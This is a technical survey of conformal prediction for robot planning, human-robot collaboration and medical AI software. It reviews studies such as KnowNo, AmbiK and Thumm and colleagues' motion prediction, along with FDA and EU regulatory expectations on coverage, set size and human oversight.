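Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the user asks the robot to place "the bowl" in the microwave. This example comes from Ren and colleagues, but the numbers here are invented. With 99 calibration instructions and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 85th smallest score, since 0.85 × (99 + 1) = 85. If that score is 0.78, an option needs a probability of at least 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.

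| Option | Action | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | yes |
| B | Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 | yes |
| C | Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.09 | no |
| D | Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.02 | no |
| E | An option not listed here | 0.04 | no |

The set is {A, B}, so the robot asks whether the user means the plastic bowl or the metal one. If the user had originally said "the plastic bowl", option A might have received 0.93, and the robot would have acted without asking.

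A wrong prediction set is more dangerous when it contains only one action, because the robot acts without asking. If the model gave 0.80 to the metal bowl and 0.15 to the plastic one, the set would contain only the metal bowl, and the robot would put it in the microwave. A target of 85% allows KnowNo to fail on 15% of instructions, and a possible fire counts the same as fetching the wrong drink. If the set has several actions but not the right one, the robot asks for help, and the person can stop it.

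Using letters keeps the length of an action's description from affecting its score. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long description tends to score lower than a short one. Ren and colleagues report that in simulated tasks with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help 79% of the time with letters and 100% of the time with sentence probabilities.

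The team calibrated on 400 examples and wanted 99% confidence that this calibration set would give the target coverage. As in the skin-lesion example with 200 cases, this requires a higher rank for the threshold. For an 85% target, the rank rises from 341 to 357, and average coverage rises to about 89%.

### Calibrating on whole tasks

Many instructions take several steps. If the robot got each of ten steps right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To succeed on 85% of tasks, it would have to get each step right 98.4% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps of one task are not exchangeable.

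A Bonferroni correction would allow each of the ten steps an error rate of 1.5%. But this is stricter than necessary when errors tend to occur in the same task, because a task with several errors still counts as only one failure.

KnowNo instead treats each whole task as one calibration case. The program follows the task with the correct action taken at every step, records the probability of the correct option each time, and uses the lowest one:

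task score = 1 − min over steps t of p_t(correct option).

Suppose the task is to sort three toy foods onto two plates, and the correct options receive 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80. The lowest is 0.35, so the task score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The usual rank calculation on the task scores gives one threshold, which the program applies at every step of a new task.

The correct option is in every set exactly when the lowest of its probabilities reaches the threshold. Whole tasks are exchangeable, so the ranking argument gives

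P(correct option in the set at every step) ≥ 1 − α.

The robot can compare each option with the threshold when that option arises, so it doesn't need the later steps in advance. After a wrong action, the robot may meet situations unlike those in the calibration data, but by then the task already counts as a failure.

The robot asks more questions in longer tasks. If the steps were independent, a threshold that the correct option reaches 97% of the time at a single step would be reached at every step of a ten-step task only 74% of the time. Keeping the rate for the whole task at 97% therefore requires a lower threshold, which lets more wrong options into each set.

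Sometimes several actions are acceptable, such as bringing either of two sodas. KnowNo then calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest probability. The prediction set may still contain both sodas, and the robot then asks the user to choose even though either would do.

The method guarantees, with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, that the robot will complete at least a fraction 1 − α of new tasks. Besides coverage, this guarantee requires the person to always answer correctly, the text to describe the scene accurately, and the robot to succeed in carrying out the chosen action. New tasks must also come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.

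### Tests in simulation and on real robots

Ren and colleagues drew their 400 calibration examples at random from lists of objects and instructions that they had written. Labelling them took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for tasks with several steps. These are the results with the language model PaLM-2L:

| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
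| Simulated blocks and bowls | 85% | near the target (shown as a graph) | – | 18%, 69% or 79% of tasks |
| Sorting toy food with a real arm | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Two arms, every instruction ambiguous | 85% | 84% | 9 of 10 trials | 92% of tasks |

The simulation had 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity. The robot asked least often when the instruction used unusual names for objects or colours (18%), and more often when it used vague directions such as "next to" (69%) or vague numbers (79%). The sorting test had 50 trials. Without help, the model's top option was the right plan for 62% of kitchen tasks and 41% of sorting tasks.

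In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan often enough to meet the 85% target but completed only 76% of the tasks. It failed to carry out about one in eight of its correct plans. Ren and colleagues say that part of their method's main limitation is that it assumes actions succeed.

The team also made perception easier than it would be in a home. In the sorting test, the object detector had trouble distinguishing peanut butter from a meat patty, so the team never put such items on the table together. For some hard kitchen tasks, including the one with the plastic bowl and the microwave, they gave the robot the positions of the objects and scripted its movements.

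The experiments assumed that the person always answers correctly. If the person answered wrongly 5% of the time, the share of right plans in the kitchen would fall by at most 3.4 percentage points (5% of 67%). People know their own wishes, so answering is probably easier than labelling a photograph with the help of a prediction set, but a distracted user could still err more than 5% of the time.

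As with single-class diagnoses, coverage doesn't limit the error rate among actions the robot takes without asking. In the kitchen, it acted without asking on 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from a single-option set, 39% of the actions taken without asking would have been wrong. The real share is probably lower, but it can't be calculated from the published rates. For a robot that handles knives or hot pans, calibrating on this share directly, as selective classification does, would be more useful.

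A robot using a weaker language model asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, an older model from OpenAI, the method still found the right plan for 87% of kitchen tasks, but it needed help with 86% of them, compared with 67% for the stronger model. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E regardless of their content, so calibration kept more options to compensate. The team didn't run this version on the robot.

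Ren and colleagues compared how often the robot asked for help under KnowNo and under a simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. They set the threshold so that both methods found the right plan equally often. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help on about 81% of tasks with the simpler method and about 67% with KnowNo. In the sorting test, it asked at 72% of steps with the simpler method and 58% with KnowNo.

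The introduction to the published conference paper gives the overall reduction in questions as 10–15%. An earlier preprint by Ren and colleagues gives 10–24%, and the conference paper's closing discussion still repeats that range. The 24% is the largest difference in the simulation, found for more ambiguous instructions and only at certain success levels, so 10–15% better describes what a user could expect. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the fall from 81% to 67% is 14 points but means 17% fewer questions.

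### A harder set of kitchen instructions

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo on 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, described only in text. Each pair has a clear task, such as pouring coffee into a ceramic mug, and an ambiguous one, such as pouring it into "a mug" when there is also a glass one. In 42% of the pairs, the answer depends on the user's preference, and the robot should ask. In the rest, it should use common sense or kitchen safety to decide without asking.

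The team compared KnowNo with two other conformal methods. LAP multiplies each option's score by estimates of whether the action is possible and safe. LofreeCP uses measures such as how often the model repeats an answer over several attempts, instead of the model's probabilities. They also tried simple prompting, in which the model names one action and then labels it "certain" or "uncertain".

They calibrated the conformal methods on 100 tasks, with a target of 80%, and tested all the methods on 800. They measured success by the share of key words from the intended action that appeared in the options kept. These are some of the results:

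| Method and model | Key words found, clear tasks | Key words found, preference tasks | Asked, clear tasks | Asked, preference tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 9% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 36% | 17% | 52% | 50% |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 29% | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 14% | 12% | 22% | 18% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 44% | 29% | 75% | 77% |
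| Simple prompting, GPT-4 | 69% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple prompting, Llama-3-8B | 58% | 62% | 0% | 0% |

Simple prompting found the intended action more often than the conformal methods in most comparisons. But it never asked for help, so on preference tasks the robot would have acted on a guess. The methods that did ask were no better at choosing when to ask. With Llama-3-8B, KnowNo asked for help on about half of the tasks whether they were clear or ambiguous, so its requests did not indicate ambiguity.

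The results for KnowNo with GPT-4 are harder to interpret because the test differed from the original method. Ren and colleagues have the robot ask for help whenever the set is empty or has more than one option. Ivanova and colleagues counted a request for help only when the set had more than one option. Their version also left out "an option not listed here", so no set could contain the intended action if the model hadn't written it among its four options.

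The thresholds are odd too. The appendix lists 1.00 for both GPT models and 0.26 for Llama-2-7B, which asked about more than half of the tasks. If an option needed a probability of 1 minus the listed number to stay in the set, the minimum for Llama-2-7B would be 0.74, which two options can't both reach. The listed numbers therefore seem to be the minimum probabilities themselves. An option from a GPT model then needed practically all the probability to stay in the set, so many of the sets were probably empty.

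Correct calibration would produce such a strict threshold only if the right option received nearly all the probability in at least 80% of the calibration tasks. The sets should then also have contained the right option in about 80% of the test tasks, but with GPT-4 they contained only 9% of the key words even for clear tasks. Either the team judged calibration and test answers by different standards, or the program used the wrong number as its threshold. These results are therefore weak evidence against the guarantee itself.

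The article's text and table also conflict on whether the methods can distinguish the two tasks in a pair. According to the text, only LofreeCP gave the ambiguous task a larger set in at least 10% of pairs, but the table lists 27% for KnowNo with GPT-3.5 and 40% with Llama-3-8B.

Ivanova and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 300 of the original KnowNo kitchen tasks and got results close to the published ones. The robot succeeded on 79% of tasks and asked for help on at least 80%. They suspect that KnowNo did well there because the instructions were short and the scenes contained only three or four objects. This is plausible, since a real kitchen has many more objects and its owner gives less uniform instructions. All the models in the comparison are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would do.

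### Alarms for robots that output motions

KnowNo needs a short list of options, but many newer robots use a policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motions. *SAFE* (2025) describes how the policy outputs a short sequence of motions, the robot carries out the first part, and the policy plans again from new images. A person couldn't choose from a list of all the plausible motions, so a second program computes a failure score throughout the run. If the score crosses a calibrated threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

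*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) applies this to robots that have learned surgical tasks by imitation. The calibration for each task takes only three steps:

1. Record 19 successful runs and compute the failure score throughout each one.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. For a 5% error rate, use the largest of these 19 maxima as the threshold.

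By the ranking argument, a new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all 19 maxima and setting off a false alarm. The 5% applies to the whole run because each run contributes only its maximum. KnowNo uses the lowest probability for the same reason.

Nineteen runs are the minimum for this error rate, and there is a 14% chance (0.9^19) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. The study tested each task on another 20 successful runs, too few to check the rate closely, because even with no false alarms the 95% upper bound would be 14%.

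Calibration uses only successful runs, so it limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even an alarm that never sounded would satisfy the guarantee. Only tests can show how many failures the alarm catches, and this study used 20 failed runs per type of failure in simulation and 10 on real robots.

Combining two alarms changes the balance between false alarms and missed failures. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sounds an alarm only when two scores both cross their thresholds. This makes false alarms rarer, but it misses any failure that only one of the scores detects. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses two other scores and sounds an alarm when either crosses its threshold. This can catch more failures, but two alarms with a false-alarm rate of 5% each could interrupt up to 10% of successful runs.

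The limit on false alarms also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold from successful runs of tasks already used in training. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that developers generally calibrate such alarms under the original conditions, although the policies are sensitive to changes in deployment. Successful runs with unfamiliar motions could therefore set off the alarm far more than 5% of the time.

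Identifying what went wrong is harder on new tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a program classified a real robot's failures by type. It was right 54% to 57% of the time on familiar tasks and 16% to 22% on new ones, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. A person who takes over on a new task would therefore get little useful information from the program about the cause of the failure.

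Calibration can't recover information that the sensors never recorded. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The researchers trained one model to predict spills from camera images alone and another from images and touch. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the risk of a spill below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused one. The model with touch made this mistake once.

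Kim and colleagues applied conformal calibration to the camera-only robot, based on how well its model had predicted failures. This made the robot safer but also more cautious. If the camera can't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, a robot that reliably avoids spills must treat empty bottles as cautiously as full ones.

### Tests outside the laboratory

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Ivanova and colleagues report a trial in which people used a robot at home. KnowNo ran in a real office kitchen, but the researchers chose the objects and instructions. The study of surgical robots measured detection on recorded runs, so no alarm interrupted an operation. A home trial of KnowNo would have to measure how often people answer wrongly, and whether they keep answering when the robot asks for help with two-thirds of their instructions.

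## Robots that move among people using camera-based predictions

A robot arm that shares a workbench with a person can't ask a question before every movement, so it has to estimate where the person's hands, arms and head could be over the next fraction of a second and keep out of that space. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this from camera images. The system's prediction sets contain positions in space instead of classes or actions.

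Safety systems for such robots often assume that a person may move at 2 metres per second in any direction at any time. After 0.4 seconds, a hand could be anywhere within 80 cm of where it started, so the robot has to stop even for someone who is only standing nearby. Predicting the person's movement could shrink this region.

### From camera images to regions

The system works in four steps:

1. Two cameras film the person 25 times a second. A neural network finds 13 joints, such as the wrists and knees, in each image and estimates how uncertain each location is.
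2. The program combines the two views into a position in space for each joint. It also computes how far the true position is likely to be from this estimate in each direction.
3. A second network takes the last 50 poses (2 seconds) and predicts the next 10 (0.4 seconds), again with an uncertainty for each joint.
4. Conformal calibration turns each predicted position into a sphere that should contain the joint.

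The nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by σ, the predicted standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. The usual rank calculation gives a threshold q, and the region is

C = { p : distance from p to the predicted position ≤ q × σ }.

The rule is the same as for classes, but the candidates are points in space, so set size is a volume instead of a count. Suppose q is 6. If σ is 2 cm for a clearly visible wrist, the sphere has a radius of 12 cm. If the robot's arm partly hides the wrist and σ rises to 5 cm, the radius becomes 30 cm.

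Each joint has its own threshold at each of the 10 future moments, for a total of 130 thresholds, each with a coverage target of 99.99%. This coverage has to hold in physical space, because that is where collisions happen. Thumm and colleagues cite an earlier method that instead calibrated a network's internal representation of movement. Its target was 95%, but it covered only 79.3% of actual poses.

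### How the robot checks each motion

The regions go to SARA shield, a safety program that repeats the following check every few milliseconds:

1. Take the next small step of the planned motion and add a braking manoeuvre that brings the robot to a complete stop.
2. Compute the space that the robot would sweep through until it stops.
3. Compute the space that the person could occupy in that time. The program joins the spheres of neighbouring joints, such as the elbow and wrist, into a capsule and adds the thickness of the limb.
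4. If the two spaces don't overlap, carry out the step. If they do, continue with the last motion that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

The robot therefore always has a previously checked way to stop. This keeps the person safe as long as the robot starts from rest and the regions contain the person. The predictions are for moments 40 milliseconds apart, and between them the program enlarges the spheres at 2 metres per second, by up to 8 cm.

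### Coverage and size on recorded movements

The team used Human3.6M, a public collection of recordings of actors doing everyday things such as walking and eating. They trained on five people, tested on a sixth, and calibrated on half of a seventh person's recordings. The radii in the table are calculated from the published volumes.

| How the region is set | Joint positions missed | Median volume | Median radius | Radius that 1 region in 20 exceeds |
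|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction at 2 m/s | 0.0005% | 0.686 m³ | 55 cm | 92 cm |
| Conformal, 130 thresholds | 0.016% | 0.090 m³ | 28 cm | 54 cm |
| Conformal, one threshold for everything | 0.0001% | 0.413 m³ | 46 cm | 115 cm |
| Network's own uncertainty, no calibration | 0.68% | 0.011 m³ | 14 cm | 35 cm |

Without calibration, the network's uncertainty estimates led to 68 times as many misses as the target allows. The conformal regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than regions based on the worst-case assumption, but they missed 0.016% of positions, above the target of 0.01%.

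That rate is for one joint at one moment. A prediction fails if any of its 130 spheres misses its joint, and the team calculates that at most 1.3% of predictions fail. The single threshold in the third row is based on the worst score in each prediction, much as KnowNo uses the worst step of a task. This threshold lowers the limit to 0.05%, but its largest regions are larger than those of the worst-case assumption.

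The predictions behind these figures are not independent, because consecutive ones share 49 of their 50 input poses. If one misses, the next probably will too. Thumm and colleagues measured how long such runs of misses last and reduced the number of test cases accordingly. For example, if 20,000 overlapping predictions carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the confidence limit should be calculated from 1,000. They then combined this limit with simulated positions of the person around the robot to estimate dangerous failures per hour, the unit that industrial safety standards use.

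They made no such correction for the calibration thresholds. A 99.99% target needs at least 9,999 calibration cases, and all of the cases here came from one person and overlapped heavily, so a few unusual movements may have determined a threshold. The ranking argument also doesn't apply to a different person, although the test result suggests that the thresholds worked fairly well for one.

The team also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, because the worst-case method assumes that nobody moves faster than that. The results therefore don't show how the system handles a sudden grab or a fall towards the robot.

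### Speed, interruptions and the test on a robot arm

A prediction took a median of 66 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. The cameras deliver an image every 40 milliseconds, so the program can't finish one prediction before the next image arrives. In 66 milliseconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 cm.

More than two-thirds of that time goes to two checks for unfamiliar images and movements. In the test, these checks removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. They also reject some usable images, which could stop the robot very often. If a check rejected 5% of images at random and each prediction needed 50 accepted images in a row, 92% of predictions would be blocked (1 − 0.95^50).

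To avoid this, the program fills a gap with its own earlier prediction and resumes normal operation after three accepted images. This raised the share of time steps with a valid motion prediction from 68.7% to 74.7%, so about a quarter still had none. The calibration doesn't cover the filled-in predictions. In their introduction, Thumm and colleagues write that this method reduced interruptions "in real-world operation" by 24%, but the figure comes from the stored recordings.

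Thumm and colleagues also ran the system on a Franka Emika arm. In every trial, the robot stopped completely before the person could reach it. The researchers don't report the number of trials. They also don't report how long tasks took or how often the robot stopped unnecessarily, which matters because a robot that hardly ever moved could have produced the same result.

### When the robot's movements change what it sees

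A mobile robot's camera views depend on where the robot goes. Suppose engineers calibrate its obstacle detector on views from its usual route, and the new margins keep the robot further from furniture. It then sees the furniture from angles that were not in the calibration data. Because the calibration changed the robot's path, the new views are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) showed how a robot can change its route without weakening the guarantee, in rooms where nothing else moves. The team treated each room as one calibration case and scored it by the smallest margin that would make the detected boxes cover all the furniture from every position the robot might take. The resulting margin is valid on any route. In practice, the team checked a fixed sample of positions.

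For an 85% target, calibrating on the worst error over positions gave a margin of 73 cm, while calibrating on the average error gave 2 cm. The team then tested both margins on a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. The robot was safe in 90% of trials with the large margin but hit a chair in half of the trials with the small one. With 30 trials, the 95% interval for the 90% figure runs from 73% to 98%. The team had calibrated in simulation, so the guarantee didn't formally extend to the real room.

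A margin of 73 cm would close many gaps between chairs if it stayed that large. The robot avoids this by treating a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it so. If the calibration holds, each enlarged box contains the obstacle, so the overlap between boxes contains it too, and this overlap shrinks as the robot looks from new angles. As a result, the robot's paths were about as long as with the small margin.

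This doesn't work for a person, who may move between two views. People also react to robots, for example by flinching from a moving robot arm or reaching around it. The Human3.6M recordings don't show these reactions because the actors had no robot beside them.

### Errors that depend on the situation

Camera images can blur at high speed, and lidar beams can reflect badly at certain angles, so a single error bound for the whole journey has to be wide enough for the worst part. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues instead divide the robot's possible states, such as its positions on a track, into areas and give each area its own bound.

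For each calibration run, the researchers record the largest error within each area and apply the rank calculation to these maxima. The areas share the total error allowance, so if three areas get 1%, 1% and 3%, the chance that any bound fails during a run is at most 5%. Dividing the 5% equally among 90 time steps instead would leave each step only 0.056% and require at least 1,799 calibration runs.

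Geng and colleagues used the bounds to compute every position a vehicle might reach. In one test, a simulated car estimated its position on a hill from blurred images. With seven areas, the computed range of positions was 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, and coverage was 95.2% against a 95% target. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two areas, the range was larger than with any of the time-based bounds.

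The gain was much smaller for a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar. The area it might reach shrank by only about 0.5%, and its guaranteed minimum distance from the wall rose from 20 cm to 21 cm. Such computations happen before the robot runs, so they don't slow it down, but engineers would have to repeat them after changing the controller.

### Adjusting the regions while the robot runs

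All these methods choose their thresholds in advance, so they can't respond if the lighting or the people change. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès proposed a correction after every prediction:

next allowance = current allowance + step size × (target error rate − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the region missed the true position and 0 if it didn't. A smaller allowance means a larger region. The table shows three updates with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05. The radii and errors are invented.

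| Prediction | Allowance | Radius | Actual error | Miss | Next allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12 cm | 15 cm | 1 | 0.100 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 16 cm | 9 cm | 0 | 0.055 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 0) = 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 15 cm | 20 cm | 1 | 0.060 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 1.5% |

Another miss would bring the allowance to −3%. By convention the region then covers all of space, so the robot has to stop. The allowance rises by 0.5 percentage points after each prediction without a miss, so the robot would stay stopped for seven predictions.

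Adding up the updates gives a limit on the total number of misses. After T predictions,

misses = target × T + (first allowance − latest allowance) / step size.

A region that covers everything can't miss, so the allowance never falls below −4.5% in this example. The number of misses in T predictions is therefore at most 0.10 × T + 2.9, or 102 in 1,000, for any sequence of data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) stresses that the correction, which it uses in a safety analysis, doesn't need exchangeability between time steps.

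However, the limit doesn't control when the misses happen. Suppose a person stands still for 100 predictions without a miss. The allowance rises from 10% to 60%, and the regions shrink. If the person then lunges towards the robot, the regions could miss 14 times in a row before they cover all of space again. At 25 predictions a second, that is more than half a second, long enough for a collision. Yet the miss rate over all 114 predictions would be 12%, close to the target.

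An engineer could prevent the allowance from rising above 10%. The limit on total misses would still hold, and the lunge could cause at most three misses in a row, but the robot would lose the smaller regions it gets while the person stands still. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods without anyone having to know in advance how quickly the data will change. These bounds apply to averages over a period, so they don't guarantee coverage at any particular moment.

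The correction also requires the true outcome soon after each prediction. A robot that predicts 0.4 seconds ahead must wait that long to see where the hand went, and it makes ten more predictions in the meantime. In the lunge, this delay could cause up to ten additional misses. The camera provides only another estimate of the hand's position, and the robot's arm may block the view when it is closest to the hand. Confirming a diagnosis from a tissue slide could take days.

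### The cost of large regions

A prediction region that fills the whole room will always contain the person, but a robot that has to stay out of it cannot move. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) trains networks to predict this effect, estimating how much safety measures will slow a robot down.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, give travel times. They simulated a robot crossing five maps with sensor faults, such as missed glass and hidden obstacles. They compared planning without a margin, with a fixed conformal margin, and with a learned one. For the learned margin, a small network looks at features such as the width of the passage and chooses a distance for each point on the path. Calibration then adds the same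 correction to all of them. These are the success rates and travel times on three of the maps:

| Map | No margin | Fixed margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 81.6%, 18.5 s | 89.2%, 21.0 s | 92.8%, 19.3 s |
| Shopping mall | 75.6%, 45.3 s | 86.8%, 49.5 s | 90.4%, 47.1 s |
| Narrow passages | 72.0%, 34.7 s | 85.2%, 39.9 s | 89.6%, 37.2 s |

On these maps, the fixed margin increased travel time by 9% to 15%, and the learned margin by 4% to 7%. The learned margin also had the higher success rate, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to leaving more room at doorways and corners and less in wide passages. They don't separate collisions from trips that failed because the planner found no route, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is in safety.

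A test of computing time and power use ran on a small computer of the kind a robot can carry, using object detection instead of navigation. The learned score added about 3.5 milliseconds per image, and the computer still processed 39 images a second. Power use rose from 35 to 38 watts, although the abstract gives a figure below 30.

The learned score is less suitable for avoiding people nearby. The team set a lower coverage target for objects that look large in the image. Coverage was 84.7% for these objects and 94.2% for small ones. A person close to the robot fills much of the image, so they would tend to get the lower coverage.

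Large margins can also leave a robot with no permitted action. In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, Suganda and Hu (2026) simulated a robot that must follow another and keep it in its camera's view. The follower's position estimates are worst near the edge of the view. They computed separate margins for three zones from 450 calibration runs, with error allowances of 1% near the edge, 10% further in and 45% in the middle. At each step, a safety filter changes the follower's command only as much as needed to keep the leader in view with the margin added.

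Across 100 simulated trials, the follower succeeded in 95% with the three margins. With the cautious edge margin everywhere, it succeeded in 73%, often failing because no command satisfied the filter. It succeeded in 23% with the small margin from the middle zone and in 4% with no margin.

Suganda and Hu set the smallest error allowance where an error does the most harm. Geng and colleagues let an algorithm divide the allowance to keep the bounds small, which tends to give more of it to the areas with the largest errors. If those areas are also the most dangerous, as they are at the edge of the camera's view, this approach would weaken protection there.

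The formal guarantee for the three zones together is only 44%, because their error allowances total 56%. Suganda and Hu explain that a large error in the middle of the view rarely makes the follower lose the leader, yet it counts as a failure under the theorem. The 95% success rate therefore comes from the simulation, not the theorem, and trials with real robots would have to confirm it.

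## What medical and robot safety rules require of coverage and set size

None of the main medical and robot safety rules specifies a coverage level or a maximum set size. The rules require manufacturers to show that a product is accurate enough, control its risks and monitor its performance in use. Machine safety standards set numerical limits on dangerous failures per hour, which coverage doesn't measure. In the robot studies, researchers chose their own coverage targets, which ranged from 75% for sorting toy food to 99.99% for the positions of a worker's joints.

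The rules also differ in legal force. Manufacturers must obey laws, but standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In the EU, a product that follows a standard officially listed under a law is presumed to meet the parts of that law that the standard covers. Guidance from a regulator is advice on how to comply with the law.

### Medical software in the United States

The most detailed US text on AI in medical devices is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published as a draft in January 2025. The final version, which will still be only advice, was in the second tier of an earlier FDA list of planned guidance. In October 2026 it was among the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

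The draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they calibrated the model's output and chose any thresholds. It also recommends that a device's public summary describe "the statistical confidence level of predictions" where this applies. Either a prediction set with a 95% coverage target or a single diagnosis with a probability would fit that description.

Elsewhere the draft uses "uncertainty" in a different sense and suggests measuring it with repeatability studies, which test whether a device's output stays the same when someone measures the same patient again. A classifier that gave the same wrong diagnosis every time would score perfectly in such a study, so repeatability can't replace coverage.

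The draft's statistical advice is stricter than the practice in most of the studies described so far. It recommends that the manufacturer set a performance goal in advance and compare it with the confidence limit, not with the measured rate. The Stockholm system would have failed a goal of 99% coverage of cancers. Its measured coverage was 99.7%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 98.4%. The draft also recommends intervals that account for several observations from the same patient, which would have widened this one.

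Manufacturers should also report results by sex, age, race, disease, hospital and equipment. A subgroup needs to be large enough for a formal statistical test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. So a company could report coverage for melanoma on dark skin from a few cases without having to show that the coverage reaches the target.

Test data should generally come from hospitals that didn't supply the development data, and the draft suggests that at least three US sites may be appropriate. This suits a fixed classifier but is awkward for conformal prediction, whose guarantee requires calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If the manufacturer recalibrates at every hospital, each hospital has its own threshold, so a trial at three sites tests the recalibration procedure, and a fourth hospital would still have to check its own result. The draft's example model card,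 a short public description of a device, has room for instructions on such local testing.

#### Cases the software declines to answer

FDA warns in the draft that software can look better if it discards hard cases. In its example, two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs as low quality. That app appears more accurate, although some of the rejected photographs may have been good pictures of difficult lesions. FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating the results as if the model had got all of them wrong.

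The advice concerns quality checks, but it can be extended to prediction sets. In Stockholm, one of the 619 single-class answers was wrong, an error rate of 0.16%. Counting the 175 flagged biopsies as errors raises the rate to 22.2% of all biopsies, which is too harsh if a pathologist reads the flagged ones. The draft offers a better test, a reader study comparing doctors working with and without the device.

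The consultancy Emergo by UL expects manufacturers to consider displaying confidence levels and making users check the output when confidence falls below a threshold, which is effectively deferral. It is unclear how many authorised devices already display their uncertainty, because FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices doesn't record it. Counting them would require reading each device's summary, and the summaries may not mention it.

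#### Where a number could become binding

Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA generally doesn't require these applications to include a plan for monitoring performance. But when it authorises the first device of a new type, it can set "special controls" that every later device of that type must meet.

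The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two recent examples. One is for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule, where special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. FDA could likewise use special controls to set a minimum coverage for cancers in one type of biopsy software without changing the rules for any other device.

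US law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from medical device regulation, and FDA published new guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the exclusion is likely to cover a program that uses ordinary clinical information and lists options with the reasoning behind them. Programs that interpret images or signals are still regulated, so software that produces prediction sets from biopsies, skin photographs or head scans is regulated as a device, however many diagnoses the sets contain.

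Set size could affect the legal status of a program that uses only symptoms and single laboratory results. A set with three diagnoses looks like a list of options, but a single-class set is one specific diagnosis. Software that gives a specific diagnostic output fails the test for exclusion, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). FDA intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. A single-class set doesn't establish that only one option is clinically appropriate, because the other diagnoses were excluded only for falling below a statistical threshold.

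### Medical software in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires diagnostic devices, including software, to have "sufficient accuracy" for their purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. Software that reads tissue slides generally comes under a companion law on in vitro diagnostics, which lists measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. Neither law mentions prediction sets. A manufacturer that used them would still have to show how they perform for the intended purpose, including what happens to patients whose sets don't give a clear answer.

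Article 15 of the EU AI Act will also require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life. The instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. The manufacturer could declare coverage and average set size, but the article doesn't require either.

Article 14, on human oversight, has clearer consequences for the design of prediction sets. The people supervising a system must be able to interpret its output, understand its limits and override it. A program that forced a doctor to choose from the listed diagnoses, as in the experiments by Straitouri and colleagues, would conflict with this. A program would also be hard to supervise if it gave no visible sign when it made no prediction, as was apparently the case with the San Diego sepsis alert.

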